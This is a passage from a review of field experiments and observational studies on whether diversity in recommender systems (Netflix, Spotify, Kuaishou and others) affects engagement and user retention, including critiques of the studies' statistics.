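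Concentration here is the sum of the squares of all titles' shares of viewing. Ten equally popular titles would score 0.1, and a single title with all the viewing would score 1. The table shows the estimated changes from the current system. *Matrix factorization*, an older method of personalisation, predicts a user's tastes from patterns in what many users have watched.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
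|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

The estimates have no uncertainty intervals, but Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a randomised experiment. For five weeks, they showed some categories of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the observed shifts. This supports the model's predictions for modest changes to the home page, but a page of random titles would be a much larger change and might make users stop trusting the recommendations.

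Concentration here refers to the whole audience's viewing, which can be varied even if each person watches a narrow range of titles. The Netflix estimates are therefore consistent with the growing differences between Spotify's listeners, but they don't show whether personalisation broadens or narrows what each person watches.

### Do people with broad tastes stay longer?

Zielnicki and colleagues describe diversity as beneficial in the long run because earlier work found that it correlates with satisfaction, but they did not measure long-run satisfaction themselves. For the earlier work, they cite a 2024 field experiment by Chen, Chan and colleagues on a more diversified recommender, and *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020), which is observational apart from one short experiment.

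Anderson and colleagues represented each song as a list of 40 numbers, or vector, chosen so that songs that often appear in the same playlists have similar vectors. If a user played song j w_j times, and μ is the weighted average of the vectors s_j of all the songs they played, the user's score is

$$GS = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j \cos(s_j, \mu).$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, so a low score means broad listening. Someone who plays one song all month scores 1, while someone who splits their time equally between two songs scores 0.71 if the songs' vectors are equal in length and at right angles.

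The researchers checked whether tens of millions of paying users who were active in July 2018 were still active a year later. They compared people who had played similar numbers of songs. Among the least active users, the narrowest listeners left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, and the broadest at 5 points above it. Among highly active users, the rate was 3 points above the average for the narrowest listeners and 7 points below it for the broadest.

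The pattern was similar for people on the free version. Among the most active of them, the broadest listeners became subscribers at a rate 38 points above average, while the rate for the narrowest was 3 points above average.

The number of songs played can't explain these very large differences. But Anderson and colleagues point out that broad listening and loyalty may both be signs of an enthusiastic music lover. A family that shares one account will also have a varied history, and may be slow to cancel because several people use it. Someone who subscribed to hear one new album will have a narrow history and may leave soon. Adding unfamiliar genres to the recommendations would not make people stay in any of these cases.

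Users' breadth scores are also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.72 between successive months and 0.56 after a year. Anderson and colleagues take this as evidence that breadth is an inherent trait. If they are right, the differences between broad and narrow listeners mostly reflect different kinds of people, and we can learn little from them about what would happen if the same person's listening changed.

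People whose listening became broader over the year moved away from algorithmic playlists and radio and towards music they had chosen themselves. Adding variety to a recommender would instead rely on the algorithm to broaden listening. Even if people become more attached to a service when they explore music on their own, they may not when an algorithm adds the variety.

The study's one experiment randomly varied how Spotify ordered songs in seven playlists, each devoted to a decade, for 540,000 users of the free version over one week. Ordering songs by similarity to the user's taste, instead of by popularity, raised the number of songs played by 25.7 per cent for narrow listeners and 10.0 per cent for broad ones. Skips also rose, by 2.9 per cent for narrow listeners and 4.7 per cent for broad ones.

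Close matches therefore helped both groups in the short run, and narrow listeners gained more. This makes it harder to use variety to keep people from leaving, because the listeners most likely to leave also respond best to familiar-sounding music.

### Does adding variety or exploration help?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ConAlign*, tested a recommender on Kuaishou that learns from deliberate exploration. At random moments, the platform inserts a randomly chosen video from its whole collection into a user's feed. It does this rarely, to limit annoyance. Ordinary viewing data cover only videos that the algorithm already expected the user to like, so the random videos reveal tastes it would otherwise miss.

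The system trains one neural network on the ordinary data and a second on the random videos. The second network also learns to imitate the first's internal representation of a video and user wherever the first predicts better. The system ranks videos by the second network's scores. This design keeps the ranking from relying entirely on past recommendations while still using the much larger supply of ordinary data.

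Zhang and colleagues first checked for seven days that the groups behaved alike, then ran what they call a long-term test on 10 per cent of Kuaishou's traffic.

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | +0.069% | 0.01% to 0.13% |
| Core retention measure | +0.029% | 0.005% to 0.055% |
| Interest categories per user | +0.097% | 0.01% to 0.18% |
| Concentration of categories shown | −0.083% | −0.15% to −0.02% |
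| Completed plays | +0.277% | 0.11% to 0.45% |
| Watch time | +0.075% | −0.06% to 0.20% |

On a platform with 100 million daily users, a gain of 0.069 per cent would be 69,000 people, with an interval from 10,000 to 130,000. Gains this small can therefore matter commercially, but these are close to the smallest the test could detect. Zhang and colleagues report eight measures, and each additional measure increases the chance of a false positive. After a strict correction for this, only the increase in completed plays would remain significant. That correction is probably too strict, because the measures are related and retention was a main target from the start.

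It is less clear whether diversity caused the gain. Completed plays rose the most, which suggests that the new system was better at finding videos people liked. Better matches could have brought users back even if the mix of categories had stayed the same.

They could also have raised the number of interest categories. The platform counts a category once a user has given it enough positive feedback within seven days. Suppose the threshold is five completed videos, and a user completes 50 comedies, 30 sports videos, 16 cookery videos and 4 travel videos in a week, which makes three categories. If the user then completes 25 per cent more of each, travel reaches five and the count rises to four, although the proportions haven't changed.

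The concentration measure doesn't have this problem because it describes what the system showed, so feeds did become slightly more varied. But the new model also matched items to users better. To separate the two effects, Kuaishou would need a third group that received the new model while a rule kept the mix of categories at its old level. If retention rose just as much in that group, the added variety would not have caused the increase.

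The test probably also doesn't measure any harm that exploration does to the user experience. The random videos are a permanent part of the platform, so presumably both groups saw them. If so, the comparison shows the benefit of learning from exploration that happens anyway.

Wang and colleagues ran a live test that rewarded an algorithm for raising the entropy of a user's consumption. This targeted diversity more directly, but they measured only a proxy for whether users stayed.

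### An accidental experiment in exploration

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms that was meant to reduce late-night use. For a week from 29 April 2022, only between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It promoted them only to a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and stopped for each user once they had received one.

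The analysis followed 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5 per cent of the promoted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the others. The campaign backfired, with the promoted group spending 2.2 per cent more time in the app that week and 14.8 per cent more between 1 and 5 a.m. Their total use then stayed 0.8 to 1.0 per cent higher for six weeks, and their night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

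Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. A recommender that underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos rarely shows them any, so the error persists, as it would under a greedy policy. The reminder helped correct this by showing some users a video that the normal ranking would have left out, and the recommender learned from their response.

In support of this, they found a lasting change in the mix of recommendations. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos was 3.9 per cent higher than in the control group and that of anime 2.5 per cent higher, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4 per cent. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

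But the share of celebrity entertainment itself was only 0.6 per cent higher in those weeks, which is odd if users had revealed a hidden taste for celebrities. Time of day could also explain the shift. The promoted group used the app more at night, and if people watch more games and anime then than during the day, the average mix would change even if the recommender had learned nothing about anyone's tastes.

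The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder only because of the promotion, a single video of under 30 seconds raised their total use that week by 13.5 per cent and nearly doubled their night-time use. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for such a small change.

The first week's gain in total use is unlikely to be due to chance. The published standard errors are calculated as if each user's eight days came from eight different people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. They give an interval of 1.8 to 2.5 per cent for the gain. In the worst case, where each user behaves identically every day, the interval would widen to about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, which still excludes zero. The gains in later weeks are less certain, as each is about two standard errors above zero.

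If the explanation is right, one forced trial can have effects that last for weeks, and a test that stopped with the campaign would have missed most of the effect. It is unclear whether users benefited, because the platform wanted them to use the app less at night. The results show which categories gained but not whether each person's feed became more varied, since exploration can lead a recommender from one narrow mix to another that holds attention better.

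Pinterest tried a more direct change to what users saw, balancing the range of skin tones in suggested content. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) reports that in a field experiment in six countries, engagement with previously under-represented content rose by 15 per cent and overall activity on the platform did not change. This kind of variety seems to have done the platform little harm, but it concerns the people in the pictures, so the result may not apply to boredom with a topic.

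### Tests in which similar items did better

*WATCHLENS* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents software for running video experiments outside the large platforms and demonstrates it on 30 university students. For four days, the students spent at least 20 minutes a day watching short videos from a collection of 1,000 popular ones in five categories. The home feed always drew evenly on all five. When a student opened a video, the further suggestions were either all from the same category or an even mix of categories. Every student had each version for two days, and half the group had them in the opposite order.

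| Median per student | Similar videos | Mixed videos |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per video | 44.8 | 34.0 |
| Seconds watched per session | 1,079 | 700 |
| Videos per session | 25 | 23 |

Students' sessions lasted about 54 per cent longer with similar suggestions than with mixed ones. With mixed suggestions, they returned to the home feed more often, after 31 per cent of videos instead of 25. They left the app about equally often, after 3.0 and 2.5 per cent of videos. All three differences were statistically significant, though the study gives no confidence intervals.

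The students had just picked a video from a mixed feed, so the list of similar videos offered more of what they had chosen. If they tired of the category, they could return to the mixed feed with one click. The experiment therefore compared variety on demand with variety that students got whether they wanted it or not, and variety on demand did better.

This experiment provides little evidence about long-run boredom. Two days per version is too short to detect slow satiation, and the students had agreed to watch for 20 minutes a day, so they were less free to leave than ordinary users. Longer viewing also doesn't necessarily mean greater satisfaction.

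For *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran a film recommender for 53 days with 22 participants in six countries. Participants could switch at any time between a standard personalised list and a diversified one, in which 60 per cent of the films came from a range of genres. They clicked on 65.4 per cent of the standard recommendations and 62.1 per cent of the diversified ones. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation when they have the choice.

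The evidence for that is weak. The study collected 1,867 recommendations. If half came from each list and the clicks were independent, the difference of 3.3 points would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 95 per cent interval would run from about 1 point in favour of the diversified list to almost 8 points in favour of the standard one. The true interval is probably wider, because all the clicks came from the same 22 people.

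Participants also chose when to switch lists. Someone may turn to the diversified list because nothing in the standard one appeals to them that evening, and a person in that mood will probably click less on any list. Random assignment would have removed this problem.

Even at face value, the loss is small for such a large change to the list. Over the 53 days, clicks on the diversified list fell slightly while clicks on the standard list stayed level. Growing boredom with the standard list would more likely have produced the opposite pattern, but with so few participants the trend could easily be due to chance.

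### Why the findings differ

The table compares the main studies. Brackets show 95 per cent intervals, and those for Luo and colleagues and for Slokom and Bellogin are rough calculations from their published results.

| Study | Users and assignment | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | 852,937 new podcast listeners, random | 2 weeks | Personalised or popular podcasts | Entropy of existing tastes' listening −11.3% (−12.3 to −10.0); streams +28.9% |
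| Anderson and colleagues | Tens of millions of subscribers, not assigned | 1 year | Broad or narrow listeners | Broad listeners' departure rate 10 to 25 points lower |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | 2 million viewers, modelled | 35 days | Popular titles or current system | Engagement −12%; concentration +42.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10% of traffic, split test | "Long-term" | Model that learns from random videos | Daily users +0.069% (0.01 to 0.13) |
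| Luo and colleagues | 200,000 users, random | 1 week, then 8 weeks of follow-up | One promoted video | App use +2.2% (1.2 to 3.1) in the first week |
| *Designing Inclusive Platforms* | Pinterest users in six countries, field experiment | – | Balanced skin tones | No change in overall activity |
| Kim and Lee | 30 students, each had both versions | 4 days | Similar or mixed suggestions | 54% longer sessions with similar videos |
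| Slokom and Bellogin | 22 people, chose for themselves | 53 days | Standard or diversified list | Clicks 3.3 points higher on standard list (−1 to 8) |

Differences in test length may explain some of the disagreement, since boredom takes time to build up. The students who preferred similar videos had each version for only two days, while the favourable result from Kuaishou comes from a longer test. But the 53-day film study slightly favoured the standard list, and the gain in total use that followed the sleep campaign faded after six weeks. The longer tests also differ from the shorter ones in almost every other respect, so the effect of time can't be isolated from the table.

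In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) argue that timing explains why studies disagree about whether recommenders narrow consumption. Using data from Amazon and Last.fm, they simulated shoppers and music listeners who took some of their choices from a recommender and made the rest themselves. At the end of a simulation, users who relied more on the recommender often had more varied consumption. Yet at any fixed level of reliance, each user's consumption became less varied over time. A study that compared users at only one point in time could therefore suggest that recommenders broaden consumption, even while every user's consumption was narrowing.

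The recommender may not be responsible for that decline. Barlacchi and colleagues found that the level of reliance mainly affected how varied consumption was at the start, not how it changed afterwards. When simulated users choose for themselves, 80 per cent of the items they consider are either popular with everyone or ones they have often picked before. That rule could narrow their consumption even without recommendations. The simulation also leaves out boredom, which would push users towards more variety.

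Personalisation narrowed what people consumed in podcasts and news but not in shopping, which may partly reflect differences between these domains. A person who has bought a tent rarely needs a second one, so a shop has good reason to suggest something else, whereas a listener who enjoyed one crime podcast may well want another. The results may also differ because the retail study measured the diversity of products sold, while the Spotify study looked at categories of content.

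In the Spotify playlist test, narrow listeners gained two and a half times as much from close matches as broad listeners did, which shows that the type of user matters at least in the short run. An average can hide such differences, as with the light and heavy readers in the comics experiment, and the mix of users differs greatly between a group of students and a tenth of Kuaishou's traffic.

The results seem to depend more on how the researchers created variety. On Kuaishou, feeds became more varied because the system had found more things that people liked, and completed plays rose. In the student and film studies, a fixed rule filled much of the list with other categories, whether or not the user had shown any interest in them. According to the Netflix estimates, recommending random titles, which adds variety without regard to relevance, would lower engagement by 16 per cent and concentration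 by only 2.5 per cent. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no study compared the two ways of adding variety on the same users.

The small studies could not have detected an effect on retention as small as the one found on Kuaishou. If 80 per cent of users normally remain after a given period, a 0.029 per cent increase would raise that figure to about 80.02 per cent. By the usual formula, a test would need nearly 50 million users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Platforms can reduce that number by measuring the same users repeatedly and adjusting for their earlier behaviour, but 30 students would still be far too few. A finding of "no difference" in how often people left therefore doesn't contradict a gain of a few hundredths of a per cent.

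These tests and the ElliQ trial changed the mix of items, the ranking method or a single exposure. None of them varied how soon the same song, video or genre came back, which is what the bandit models of satiation are about.
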